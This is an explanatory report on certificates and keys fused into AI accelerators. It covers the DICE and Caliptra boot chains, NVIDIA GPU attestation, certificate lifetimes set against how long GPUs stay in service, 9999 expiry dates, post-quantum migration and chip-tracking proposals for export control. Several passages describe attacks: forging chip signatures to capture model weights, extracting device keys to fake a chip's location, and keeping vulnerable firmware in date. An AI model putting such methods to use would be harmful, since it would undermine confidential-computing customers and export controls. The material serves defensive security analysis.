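# Certificate lifetimes, cryptographic agility and post-quantum migration for keys fused into AI chips

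## Keys in chip fuses and the certificates that vouch for them

AI accelerators, such as NVIDIA's H100 graphics processor (GPU), are processors built to train and run neural networks. Many data-centre accelerators have a cryptographic identity. At manufacture, the maker burns a secret into the chip, the chip computes signing keys from that secret, and the maker signs a certificate for the matching public keys. Anyone who trusts the maker can later use the certificate to check that a distant machine contains a genuine chip. The secret and the code that runs first at power-on stay in the silicon for as long as the chip works, which may be longer than the cryptography the maker chose for them remains secure.

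Such an identity is mainly used for attestation, in which a chip signs a report of its identity and the firmware it runs. A company that rents GPUs in someone else's data centre wants this evidence before it sends them model weights or customer records. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a remote party checks one signed report from the host processor and another from the GPU, and the GPU releases the keys for encrypted traffic only after the check succeeds. Anyone able to forge the GPU's signature could pass off ordinary software as a protected GPU and collect the weights.

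### Fuses, boot code and the root of trust

A fuse is a bit of on-chip memory that can be changed once and never changed back. Caliptra, an open security design for data-centre chips to which AMD, Microsoft and Nvidia contributed, treats an untouched fuse as 0 and a burned one as 1, so a value stored in fuses can gain ones but never lose them. The Caliptra 2.0 specification from CHIPS Alliance (2025), which maintains the design, uses this property to let the chip destroy a secret by burning every bit of it to 1. The chip cannot then store a new secret in the same fuses.

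Read-only memory (ROM) holds the first instructions the chip runs. Its contents are built into the silicon and no update can change them, so designers often keep this code short and put the next stage elsewhere. OpenTitan, another open design, has a ROM in the chip's metal layers and a "ROM extension", signed by the chip's maker, in rewritable flash memory, according to OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys*.

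A chip's root of trust is the small block of hardware and unchangeable code on which the chip's other security checks depend. It consists of fuses, ROM, a small processor, a random-number generator and circuits for cryptography. Caliptra, one such block, takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre on a modern manufacturing process and is among the first parts of the chip to start.

### Signatures, hashes and certificates

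A digital signature scheme uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs data, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. Most current chips use ECDSA, which is based on elliptic curves; RSA is an older alternative. A hash function turns data of any length into a short digest. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same digest under a sound function such as SHA-384, so its 48-byte digest can stand in for megabytes of firmware. Engineers call the digest of a piece of code or its settings a measurement.

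A public key alone does not show who holds the matching private key. Certificates supply that information. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper et al., 2008), the internet standard for the common X.509 format, defines a certificate as a data structure that binds a public key to a subject and is signed by a certificate authority (CA). The signed content includes two dates, notBefore and notAfter, between which the certificate is valid. Because any change to this content would invalidate the signature, certificates can be sent over untrusted networks and kept in unprotected storage.

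The person checking a certificate needs the CA's public key, which may itself come in a certificate from a higher CA. This forms a chain that ends at a root certificate, which the root CA signs with its own key. That signature doesn't show that the root is genuine, so the checker must already have a trustworthy copy of it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), a security analysis of NVIDIA's GPUs, describes a chain of five certificates for the H100: NVIDIA's root, one for the GPU model, one for the authority that provisions devices, one for the individual GPU, and one for the key that signs its reports.

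Sometimes a CA has to withdraw a certificate early, for instance because a private key has leaked. It can publish a signed list of withdrawn serial numbers, or run a server that answers queries about single certificates through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). Cooper and colleagues point out that a list may be out of date by as much as the interval between issues. An online server can report a withdrawal sooner, but whoever checks the certificate has to trust the server.

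### What the factory fixes for good

Much of the later argument about expiry and migration depends on which part of the chip's cryptography is being discussed. Three parts become permanent at manufacture, and they fail in different ways.

The device seed is a random secret, different on every chip, that is stored in the chip's fuses and used to compute its identity keys. Caliptra's seed, called the Unique Device Secret (UDS), is 512 bits long; Google's *Open Profile for DICE*, a set of rules for such chips, sets a minimum of 256. Anyone who learns a chip's seed can compute its private keys and impersonate that chip, but no others. Caliptra therefore stores the seed encrypted, lets only dedicated hardware decrypt it during a cold boot, and clears the decrypted value immediately after use.

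The fuses also hold a hash of the maker's firmware-signing key. The hash is not secret, and a whole product line can share it. A firmware image for Caliptra arrives with the maker's public key and a list of hashes of the keys that the maker may use. The ROM hashes the list and compares the result with the 384-bit value in the fuses. It then confirms that the key's hash is on the list before checking the signature on the firmware. If any of these checks fails, the boot stops. An attacker who obtains or forges the maker's signature can run hostile firmware on every chip that accepts the key, but may still not know the chips' seeds.

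The ROM and the circuits around it also support only certain signature schemes, hash functions and key computations. A ROM with code only for ECDSA, for example, cannot check firmware signed with ML-DSA, the lattice-based signature standard designed to resist quantum computers. It also cannot compute an ML-DSA identity key, however good the seed. Firmware that loads later may well include ML-DSA for its own purposes, but the ROM accepts that firmware after checking only an ECDSA signature, so anyone who can forge ECDSA signatures could get different firmware accepted.

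Chip designs differ in whether fixed or changeable code derives the identity keys. In Caliptra, the ROM derives them. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (2022) describes an AI accelerator, Graphcore's IPU, with a first bootloader in one-time programmable memory and a second, changeable bootloader that derives the identity keys. The maker could in principle use a firmware update to change how those keys are computed.

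The device certificate is not on this list because it is ordinary data. Some makers store parts of it in fuses, but the mathematics still allows a CA to sign a second certificate for the same key.

### From the factory to the data centre

According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, the maker of a chip with the full Caliptra subsystem has to provide the fuse contents and the device certificate before the chip can work normally.

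The procedure starts with the seed. In one version, factory equipment sets a request bit, and at the next power-up the ROM draws 512 random bits from the chip's own generator and passes them to the fuse controller. The factory then burns the fuses. Alternatively, an outside machine generates the seed and sends it to the chip, which leaves the maker with a copy that it must be sure to destroy.

Once the seed is in place, the chip can compute its device key pair. The ROM puts the public key into a certificate signing request, and factory equipment reads the request out of the chip. The maker's CA, which keeps its own private key in a tamper-resistant hardware security module, then signs a device certificate. This certificate is the maker's statement that the public key belongs to a genuine chip. In the IEEE 802.1AR standard, it is called an IDevID certificate. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM),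 a separate security chip found in many computers, has a counterpart called the endorsement certificate.

The weak spot is the path between the chip and the CA. The CA receives only a request, so an intruder on that path could submit a request for their own key and get a real certificate for it. CHIPS Alliance warns that Caliptra 1.0 alone does not fully prevent this; version 2.0 adds integrity protection for the request. Makers can also limit the harm by dividing certificate issuance among several CAs. For the TPMs in its network switch trays, NVIDIA uses a root CA, an intermediate CA below it, and separate issuing CAs for each manufacturing facility.

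A chip can leave the factory without a certificate. Google's profile allows three arrangements. The maker can generate the seed and certificate in advance and inject both, run a CA in the factory, or keep only a hash of each chip's public key and have an online CA issue the certificate on request. Under the third arrangement, a chip could get its first certificate years after it was made, based on the stored hash.

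### How each boot layer certifies the next

The device key identifies the chip but not the firmware running on it. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a scheme from the industry standards body Trusted Computing Group, adds information about the firmware. Both Caliptra and the Graphcore design follow it.

DICE treats the boot as a stack of layers. Before a layer hands over control, it hashes the code and settings of the next layer and mixes the hash with its own secret. In simplified form:

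- CDI₁ = KDF(seed, H(layer 1))
- CDI₂ = KDF(CDI₁, H(layer 2))

Here H is a hash function and KDF is a key derivation function, which combines a secret with other input to produce a new secret from which nobody can feasibly recover the old one. The output, called the Compound Device Identifier (CDI), is the secret that the next layer receives. A further computation derives each layer's key pair from its CDI, and the device key pair from the seed in the same way.

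In Google's profile, the ROM first measures the first firmware and computes CDI₁. It then derives the device key pair from the seed and blocks access to the seed until the next boot. Next, it derives the firmware's key pair from CDI₁ and uses the device's private key to sign a certificate for the firmware's public key. Finally, it destroys the device's private key and starts the firmware, passing it CDI₁ and the certificate. The firmware can repeat the procedure for whatever it loads.

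Changing a single byte of the first firmware changes CDI₁, and with it the keys of that layer and every later one, so altered firmware cannot compute the original's keys. The device key depends only on the seed in this profile, so it is the same at every boot. The maker's CA therefore has to sign only once, and the chip issues the upper certificates itself. The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Certificate Profiles* (2026), a draft for public review, calls a layer that does this an embedded certificate authority. Caliptra boots and produces its whole chain in under 200 milliseconds.

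Caliptra also provides an owner-level identity key, the LDevID, derived from the device seed and from fuses that the chip's owner can program after delivery. The owner can issue its own certificate for this key. According to the Open Compute Project, this protects the owner against someone who extracted the seed in the supply chain, because the seed alone is no longer enough to derive the key.

### The challenge, years later

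*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives standard names to the parties involved when a chip in a data centre has to prove what it is. The chip is the attester. The verifier checks the chip's evidence, and the relying party acts on the result, for example by releasing the key to an encrypted model. The chip's maker is an endorser, which makes statements about the hardware that the verifier accepts as a starting point.

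The verifier sends a random number (a nonce). Firmware on the chip signs it with a key from the top of the DICE stack and returns the signature along with the certificates, which contain the measurements of each layer. A correct signature on a fresh nonce shows that the reply is not a recording of an earlier one. The verifier then checks every signature in the certificate chain, up to a root it already trusts, and compares the measurements with values for known good firmware.

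NVIDIA's verifier for the H100 follows this pattern with some extra precautions, and runs inside the customer's protected virtual machine. Three of the five certificates reach it through the GPU's driver, which an attacker might have altered, so it replaces the root certificate in that set with a local copy. It also checks the status of each certificate with NVIDIA's OCSP server. It requests the report only after these steps, then compares the report's 64 measurement records with a reference file that has its own certificate chain. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* pieced together some of the chip's internal workings from patents and talks because the hardware is proprietary, but the verifier's side of the exchange is open to inspection. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the result includes the nonce and the expiry date and revocation status of the reference file's certificates.

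Every link in this procedure except the hashes and the nonce is a signature, and most chips in service use ECDSA signatures. A large quantum computer running Shor's algorithm could compute an ECDSA or RSA private key from the public key, and could then sign as the chip, its maker's CA or the firmware team. The best general quantum attack on a random seed or a hash is Grover's search, which at most halves the effective length in bits, so finding a 256-bit seed would still take around 2¹²⁸ steps. The post-quantum option in Google's profile accordingly replaces the signature scheme with ML-DSA but keeps the same lists of acceptable hash and key derivation functions. A seed of adequate length can produce post-quantum keys as readily as ECDSA keys if the chip has code to compute them.

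## How long accelerators stay in service and how long their certificates must last

A chipmaker has to choose the dates in a device certificate before anyone knows how long customers will run the chip. Five to ten years is a common planning figure for AI accelerators. The lower end matches how long companies expect to use their servers, as recorded in their accounts. The upper end is an estimate of how long the hardware keeps working, and there is less evidence for it.

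### Accounting life

Companies depreciate servers, spreading the cost over their expected useful life, and publish the number of years they assume. Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2026 gives two to six years for servers and network equipment. In July 2026 Microsoft lengthened its estimate for datacentres and office buildings from 15 years to 25, but that change does not apply to the machines inside them.

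In January 2025, Meta and Amazon changed their estimates of the useful life of their servers in opposite directions. Meta extended most of its servers and network equipment to 5.5 years, which lowered its depreciation for the year by $2.92 billion, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*. Amazon had raised its estimate from five years to six a year earlier, but returned some servers to five. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025 attribute the change to the faster pace of technology development. According to Hudson Labs, it added $1.4 billion in depreciation. Fortune (2026) lists Alphabet among four companies that depreciate GPUs over roughly five or six years. The business newspaper Calcalist reports that Meta has extended some non-AI servers to seven years, the longest of these figures.

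The accounting analyst Steve Cooper (2026) points out in *Hyperscaler depreciation* that useful life, under both US and international rules, is the period over which the reporting company expects to use an asset, so these numbers are not measurements of the hardware. Two companies can buy the same GPU and correctly report different lives because one of them plans to sell it after three years. That company subtracts the expected resale price from the cost it writes off, and the GPU stays in service with its new owner. Chips can also leave service sooner than a company expected when it set their useful life. Amazon took a charge of about $920 million, mostly accelerated depreciation, on equipment it had decided to retire early.

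Investors disagree about whether the estimates are too generous. The investor Michael Burry estimates that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, says software can keep old hardware productive for longer. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) sets out both positions and adds that old chips that still work do not prove the accounting right. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) gives the pessimists' figure as three years.

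The pessimists are talking about economic life. Fortune reports their argument that a GPU is obsolete once its revenue no longer covers the cost of buying and running it. Someone who buys a used GPU at a fraction of the original price has less to recover and may be able to run it for years after the first owner stopped using it, so the device certificate has to work for both owners.

### Physical life

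Cloud companies' retirement dates better indicate how long the hardware lasts. Google Cloud shut down its last P100 GPUs in September 2026, which by Zeoli's count was nine years after the chip's launch. Microsoft's Azure cloud retired the V100 at eight years, and both clouds retired the older K80 at about seven. According to Zeoli, none of these GPUs was retired because the chips had stopped working. NVIDIA also ended support for the V100's generation in its CUDA programming software at eight years, so V100 owners have to stay on an older version of CUDA.

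Those ages count from launch, so nine years is the longest any card can have been in the service. A P100 that Google installed two years after launch had been there only seven years when the service closed. These figures don't cover any later use of the cards.

Failure data also suggest a long life. The 9% annual failure rate often quoted for GPUs is a rate of job interruptions. It comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, which stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the stoppages and the GPUs' memory caused another 72, which together scale to about nine a year per hundred GPUs. Most GPU memory errors clear once the chip has remapped a faulty row and restarted.

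Zeoli prefers a count of cards physically replaced, from the Delta cluster at the US supercomputing centre NCSA. Staff there replaced six cards in all, among 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days, or 0.36% of the A100s and 0.82% of the H100s a year. If those rates held, about 96% of the A100s and 92% of the H100s would still be working after ten years, compared with 39% at a rate of 9% a year.

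The replacement rates are the right kind of evidence, but they imply only about four failed A100s and two failed H100s. Neither group had run for more than two and a half years, and chips may fail more often as they age. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's experience is somewhat reassuring about ageing. It ran 27,756 V100s at over 80% utilisation for five and a half years, and only 0.4% of them ever had a double-bit memory error, which error correction can detect but not repair.

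All GPUs that have reached retirement age predate the H100, which launched in 2022 and brought NVIDIA's current form of attestation into wide use, so nobody has yet had to attest a ten-year-old GPU of this kind. Five to ten years seems a fair description of how long one cloud company keeps an accelerator, but it is probably too low as a limit on the chip's working life, since the buyer of a nine-year-old GPU would have only one year left.

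### From service life to validity period

A maker can't give each chip a certificate that matches its actual life, so it has to plan for the chips that last longest. The clock starts when the CA signs, which is usually in the factory, and the chip may then wait for months before anyone installs it. The device certificate therefore has to satisfy:

- device certificate ≥ storage + first owner's use + later owners' use

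The CA that signs it has to last longer still. Under the internet standard for certificates, a verifier checks that the current time falls within the dates of every certificate below the root. The CA's own certificate must therefore still be valid when the last chip it certified retires:

- issuing CA certificate ≥ issuing period + longest device certificate

Suppose a CA spends five years issuing device certificates, and chips are stored for up to one year and then used for up to ten years across all owners. The last chip to get a certificate, at the end of year 5, could enter service as late as the end of year 6 and retire as late as the end of year 16. Its device certificate must therefore last 1 + 10 = 11 years, and the CA's certificate must last 5 + 11 = 16 years.

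The result depends heavily on the assumed service life. The table shows the result for different service lives, with issuing fixed at five years and storage at one year.

| Years in service | Where the number comes from | Device certificate | Issuing CA certificate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | Pessimists' economic life | 4 years | 9 years |
| 6 | Top of Microsoft's accounting range | 7 years | 12 years |
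| 9 | P100 in Google Cloud, from launch | 10 years | 15 years |
| 10 | Upper planning figure | 11 years | 16 years |
| 14 | Nine years in a cloud, then five with a second owner | 15 years | 20 years |

A maker can shorten the CA's certificate to 12 years by starting a new issuing CA every year. The fifth CA's certificate would still expire 16 years after the first CA began, so customers have to trust the maker's keys for just as long. But if a CA key leaks, the maker has to withdraw the certificates for only one year's chips instead of five years' worth. Issuing certificates on first use, as Google's profile allows, doesn't reduce the 16 years either. The device certificate shrinks to ten years, but the CA has to keep issuing for a sixth year to serve the chips that were in storage.

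Each further level in the chain adds its own issuing period to the lifetime required. A root that signs new issuing CAs for ten years would need to be valid for 26 years if verifiers check its dates too. Some makers avoid this calculation by giving device certificates an end date in the year 9999. The cryptography still has to stay secure for as long as the certificates are relied on, whatever their end date. A CA that started issuing in 2027 would have to remain trustworthy until 2043, which is later than most official deadlines for giving up ECDSA.

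The maker also has to look after its private keys for much of this time. *A Taxonomy of operational security considerations for manufacturer installed keys* (Richardson, 2025), a draft from an internet research group, mentions cases where the owner of a root signs enough lower CAs for its expected lifetime and then destroys the root's private key. This removes the risk of theft, but someone still has to sign fresh revocation information. If a CA can no longer do that, Richardson notes, every identity that depends on revocation checks becomes invalid once the last signed statements expire. Customers who use NVIDIA's verifier therefore depend on NVIDIA to keep its OCSP server running for as long as they attest their GPUs.

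Sixteen years is a long time for a company to keep a key secret without losing it. One common method splits the key among n trusted employees so that any k of them can restore it, but some of them will leave in that time. Richardson lists forgotten passwords and deaths among the ways an owner can lose access altogether.

The firmware-signing key, whose hash is in the chip's fuses, has no expiry date, but how long it must last can be calculated in much the same way. Richardson argues that such a key has to stay usable for the whole life of every device, because replacing it could mean recalling all of them. In the example, the maker would need the key for 16 years to keep updating the last chip's firmware until that chip is retired.

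### Who relies on the identity, and for how long

Confidential-computing customers need a valid certificate chain each time they attest a GPU. They want protection from the machine's operator, so the operator's assurance that an old GPU is genuine is of little use to them. The operator could still rent out a GPU with an expired certificate for ordinary work, but might lose the customers who insist on attestation.

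Data-centre operators mainly need the maker's certificate when equipment arrives. Richardson describes protocols that use it to admit a new device to a network and to prove a change of owner. The operator can then issue its own certificate for the owner-level identity, with any dates it chooses. The maker's certificate matters again when the chip changes owner. The first owner might not notice if it expired in year seven, but the next owner might then be unable to enrol the chip.

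Export control may require an identity that lasts even longer. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers evade the rules by diverting chips from other countries. One response would be a registry of each chip's identity, owner and intended location. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that a single body know where every chip is supposed to be and verify it, even after several changes of owner. That body could be the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, the chip designers or a trusted third party.

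For verification, CSET favours a central system of pings, with physical inspections to follow up leads. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the message was sent, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Delays can only make the chip seem further away than it is. The chip has to sign the reply with a key that nobody else holds, because otherwise any computer near the server could answer for a chip on another continent.

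The certificate's end date matters less here than in confidential computing, because a registry that recorded each chip's public key at the time of sale could keep checking signatures after the certificate expired. But the chip's owner has the strongest motive to extract the key and may have years to try. An owner who succeeded could leave a copy of the key on a small computer at the approved address and ship the GPU elsewhere. Anyone who could forge the chip's signatures could do the same without extracting the key.

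CSET concludes that location verification is feasible at a "non-trivial cost" and would produce useful leads, but that its shortcomings have received too little attention. It suggests that regulators initially let each responsible company choose its own method.

No US law required such checks as of early December 2026. The main proposal is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the bill would allow facility inspections, company declarations or pings, and is one of three chip-security bills that senators are considering for the annual defence bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in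 November that Nvidia staff had privately told him tracking was feasible, an acknowledgement that Newsroom America says goes further than anything Nvidia has made public. The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). On December 3 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, backed a group of bills to tighten limits on chip sales to China, Political Wire reported in *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Negotiators expected to release the final text that month.

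The three methods in the Chip Security Act place different demands on the chip's key. Company declarations don't use it. Inspectors could rely on printed serial numbers, but a registered chip's signature on a fresh nonce is much harder to fake than a label. Signatures would not fix a weakness that Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, finds in the text a House committee passed in March. That text requires only "periodic" inspections, so an owner who knows the date could move equipment beforehand. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, also objects that the bill's deadlines are too slow. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to require security mechanisms on exported chips, using techniques already feasible at enactment. A new chip generally takes longer than a year to design, so any early ping system would probably have to rely on the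 keys that makers already build into their chips.

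## Expiry dates on device certificates, from the year 9999 to fixed terms

Some device certificates have an end date in the year 9999, so in practice they never expire, rather than a term of roughly 4 to 15 years based on expected service life. The main standard for device identities recommends the 9999 date. Some makers set a fixed term instead, and Caliptra has both kinds of date in a single certificate chain.

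### What 99991231235959Z means

The value is 23:59:59 on 31 December 9999, written without punctuation and followed by a Z for universal time. Certificates use this format, with a four-digit year, for any date from 2050 onwards. Earlier dates have a two-digit year, in which 49 means 2049 and 50 means 1950.

RFC 5280 (Cooper et al.), the internet standard for certificates, sets these rules and reserves the 9999 value for certificates with no well-defined expiry date. Its example is a certificate that binds a device's model and serial number to its public key and is meant to last as long as the device.

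Cooper and colleagues define the validity period as the time during which the CA warrants that it will maintain information about the certificate's status. Taken literally, this means that a maker who sets an end date in 9999 promises, perhaps without realising it, to maintain that information for almost 8,000 years. The standard allows an issuer to stop earlier if it ensures that no valid chain leads to the certificate any longer. The issuer can revoke the CA certificates for its signing key or let them expire, and it must also stop the use of that key as a trusted root. For the owner of a working chip, the result is the same as expiry, except that the maker chooses the date later and for every chip under that CA at once.

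IEEE (2018), the engineering association that publishes 802.1AR, defines the validity period differently, as how long the issuer expects the device to be used. It expects devices with an IDevID to operate indefinitely, so it tells makers to use the 9999 value and expects verifiers to keep accepting it. Software seems to handle the date itself. In *Ensure that NSS validates certs with indefinite expiration dates*, nelson asked whether Mozilla's certificate library could handle it and found that the code already had a constant for the first day of the year 10,000.

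IEEE also requires intermediate certificates to last at least as long as the device certificates below them, so a device certificate that runs to 9999 needs intermediates that do too. The maker then can't end trust in the chain by waiting for its intermediates to expire, which is one of the methods Cooper and colleagues allow. It would have to revoke them or persuade every customer to stop trusting the root.

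If a chain breaks the IEEE rule, the CA's certificate can expire before the device's, and then nobody can fully verify the device. OPC Foundation's *Device Identity*, a standard for industrial equipment, adopts the 9999 convention but warns of this problem. Its remedy is a signed document called a ticket. CAs that have not yet expired can extend the ticket's validity by adding their signatures. If an AI chip maker writes 9999 on the device certificate but gives the CA certificate a 15-year term, the device certificate in effect lasts 15 years too.

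The end date on a TPM's endorsement certificate depends on the machine. Trusted Computing Group's *TCG EK Credential Profile for TPM Family 2.0 Level 0* (2024) states that the certificate should not expire during the normal life of the platform that contains the TPM, typically 5 to 10 years for a PC. It recommends the 9999 value for TPMs in "non-user" devices, which are expected to operate indefinitely. A data-centre machine seems closer to this second group. The profile also calls for makers to consider how long the key's algorithm will remain strong enough. A 9999 date is difficult to reconcile with that provision, because nobody expects a signature algorithm to remain secure for 8,000 years. These provisions come from the public-review draft of version 2.6; Trusted Computing Group published version 2.7 in March 2026.

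A CA can also state openly that it will not provide revocation information. Housley, Okubo and Mandel (2024) define a certificate extension for this, noRevAvail, in *No Revocation Available for X.509 Public Key Certificates*. Verifiers skip the revocation check when a certificate includes it. Housley and colleagues give IDevIDs as an example of certificates that never expire and are never revoked. They warn that the CA then cannot tell verifiers that a factory-installed key has leaked, and that the maker needs algorithms it expects to stay secure for the device's whole life.

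Caliptra's device certificate cannot include this extension because Housley and colleagues bar it from CA certificates. The device certificate is formally a CA certificate, since the device key signs the next certificate in the chain. In the Caliptra 2.0 specification, the Open Compute Project (OCP, 2025) instead recommends that makers run an OCSP server and put its address in the device certificate.

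### Dates in real chains

The table compares end dates from standards, specifications and one published certificate. A dash means that none of the documents named here gives the date, or that the chain doesn't have that level.

| Device | Root and intermediate certificates | Device certificate | Certificates made at boot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caliptra 2.0 | Each maker decides | 9999 | Owner-level identity: 9999. Firmware layers: date in the firmware manifest |
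| Any device that follows IEEE 802.1AR | Intermediates: no earlier than the device certificate | 9999 recommended | — |
| TPM in a PC (Trusted Computing Group profile) | — | Typically 5–10 years | — |
| TPM in a non-user device (same profile) | — | 9999 recommended | — |
| Intel firmware TPM, certificate from 2019 | — | End of 2049, about 30 years | — |
| NVIDIA H100 GPU | — | — | — |
| NVIDIA ConnectX-9 network chip | — | — | — |

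The Intel dates come from the endorsement certificate of one TPM, reproduced in strongSwan's *Trusted Platform Module 2.0*, a documentation page for open-source VPN software. The certificate is printed as running from 4 September 2019 to 00:59:59 on 1 January 2050. The odd hours suggest that the printout uses Central European time. If so, the certificate actually ends at 23:59:59 on 31 December 2049 in universal time, the last second that the two-digit year format can express. Intel may therefore have chosen the latest date that older software could read, rather than estimating that the TPM or its elliptic-curve key would last 30 years.

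NVIDIA's documentation for its network chips gives more detail on where certificates are stored than on when they expire. According to *ConnectX-9 Certificates*, the top three certificates are part of the device image, and the fourth has been in write-protected memory since manufacture. The chip generates the last two at each boot and keeps them in volatile memory. NVIDIA could presumably renew the top three with a new image, but the fourth looks permanent. Customers can load their own certificate chains into other slots on the chip.

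NVIDIA's OCSP service does not depend on a certificate's end date, and according to NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, customers can query it with OpenSSL, a common command-line tool. NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* lists downloadable CA certificates for the company's switch trays, with a fingerprint for each, so customers can read the dates in the files.

### How Caliptra mixes the two policies

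OCP sets an end date in 9999 for both of Caliptra's identity certificates, the maker's device certificate and the one for the owner-level identity. The chip's ROM creates the second certificate by filling in a fixed-length template, so it does not need general certificate-handling code. The template's start date is always 1 January 2023. This lets the ROM issue the certificate without the current date, but it means the start date does not show the chip's age.

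OCP describes the device certificate as non-renewable, and its storage advice helps explain why. To save flash memory, OCP recommends that makers keep only the certificate's signature in fuses and put the rest, as a template, in the firmware image. Firmware can then rebuild the certificate on request. If the maker changed the end date in the template, the signature in the fuses would no longer match.

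A maker could store a new signature elsewhere, but the new certificate would have the same serial number as the old one, because OCP requires the number to be computed from the public key, which would not change. IEEE requires serial numbers to be unique among the device certificates that a CA signs. Revocation lists also identify certificates by serial number, so revoking the old certificate would revoke its replacement too. The maker could avoid the clash by having a different CA sign the replacement.

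For firmware layers, Caliptra instead copies the certificate dates from the manifest, a signed header that comes with each firmware image. It issues one certificate for the first piece of changeable code and another for the runtime firmware, both with these dates. The owner, who also signs the image, can supply dates that override the maker's. Suppose the maker releases firmware with an end date of 31 December 2028, and a cloud company adds its own date of 30 June 2027. Every chip that boots this image issues firmware certificates that expire in June 2027. The cloud company can renew them by signing the image again with a later date and rebooting its machines.

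This lets the owner renew certificates through the ordinary firmware-update system, but a later expiry date does not necessarily bring a new key. Caliptra computes the first firmware layer's key from inputs that include a hash of the code, the chip's security state and the owner's public key. The inputs that OCP lists do not include the certificate's dates. Re-signing unchanged code would therefore produce a new certificate for the same key, and a thief who had stolen that key could use the new certificate too. To lock the thief out, the owner would need firmware with different code.

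The second limit matters to customers who rent GPUs. An owner who can override the maker's end date can presumably lengthen the term as well as shorten it, so a dishonest operator could keep old, vulnerable firmware in date indefinitely. Customers can detect this because the same certificates contain a hash of the firmware and its security version number, which the maker raises when it fixes a serious flaw. A verifier that sets a minimum version number will reject the old firmware whatever the dates on its certificates.

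### Arguments for leaving out the end date

Makers often have no way to deliver a new certificate to a chip after they sell it. The Trusted Computing Group's TPM profile allows certificates to be issued after manufacture, but it makes support for an enrolment protocol optional and lets each maker use a proprietary one. The only example it gives works only with the older TPM 1.2. A chip in a warehouse could not contact the maker, and a second owner might not know that the chip needed to.

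This argument describes existing products accurately, but the obstacle is usually a missing procedure rather than the hardware. TPMs keep their certificates in rewritable memory, and the platform's maker can decide who may replace them. Caliptra never reads its own device certificate during boot. It takes the few facts it needs about the certificate, such as the key identifier, from fuses. A verifier could therefore get a new certificate from the maker's website and combine it with the chain the chip sends, provided the new certificate kept the same name and key identifier. Makers who plan such a website before the first sale can give their chips fixed terms, but 9999 is the safer choice for chips already sold without one.

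Chips also lack a trusted clock. A chip that has just started has to get the date from an outside source, and an attacker could supply a false one. If the chip itself had to reject expired certificates, someone who controlled the machine could set the date back to make it accept an expired certificate, or set the date forward to disable the chip.

The verifier checks a device certificate's expiry date, and it is normally a server or virtual machine that can get the time from the network, so the chip's lack of a clock doesn't explain why the certificate should never expire. The lack of a clock matters more for certificates that the chip issues. Unlike a web CA, which can write today's date in a certificate and count forward 90 days, Caliptra's ROM has to copy dates from its own code or from a manifest, so it cannot issue a certificate that lasts 90 days from the current boot.

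The third argument is that hardware stays in use longer than forecast. If Google's P100s had come with certificates based on a three-year economic life plus one year of storage, the certificates would have expired after four years, but Google kept the service running for nine. Setting the expiry date too early prevents functioning chips from attesting and can cause service outages. A cautious maker will therefore choose a late date, which carries no such immediate risk.

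But this supports a long term rather than an unlimited one. Intel's 30-year term would cover any service life considered so far, including nine years in a cloud and five with a second owner. It still gives software a date on which to stop trusting the chip and sets how long the CA must maintain status information. However, such a distant expiry date does little for security in the meantime.

The standards also assume that owners will seldom use the maker's certificate. IEEE describes the IDevID as a starting point from which a network administrator can give the device a local identity. The OPC Foundation forbids the use of long-lived certificates for anything except onboarding, when an owner first admits a device. OCP likewise wants to reduce dependence on the device certificate in Caliptra. It advises owners who have registered a chip's owner-level identity not to accept any other such identity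 signed by the device key.

GPUs rented for confidential computing do not fit this pattern, because the customer needs the maker's certificate chain at every attestation, perhaps thousands of times over the life of the chip. A certificate with no expiry date is therefore harder to justify for these GPUs than for a switch that presents it once, under the owner's supervision, and the maker's online revocation service matters more.

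### Arguments for a fixed term

The usual security argument for an end date is that it limits how long a stolen key can be used. Suppose a chip has an 11-year certificate and someone extracts its device key after three years. The thief can impersonate the chip for eight more years, after which verifiers that check dates will reject the certificate. With a 9999 certificate, the thief can continue until someone discovers the theft and revokes the certificate.

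An eight-year term still gives a thief enough time for most misuse of a stolen key. Expiry protects well against theft only if the term is very short. Housley and colleagues explain that a certificate can do without revocation when its term is shorter than the time needed to detect a compromise, report it and distribute the news. All the device certificates in the table last far longer than that.

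Short terms on the firmware certificates do not make up for this, because they help only when the stolen key belongs to a firmware layer. A thief with such a key can sign certificates for later layers with any dates, but cannot change the end date on the stolen key's own certificate, which the layer below signed. A thief with the device key or the seed can make a whole new set of firmware certificates with any dates, and cannot change only the dates in the maker's certificates.

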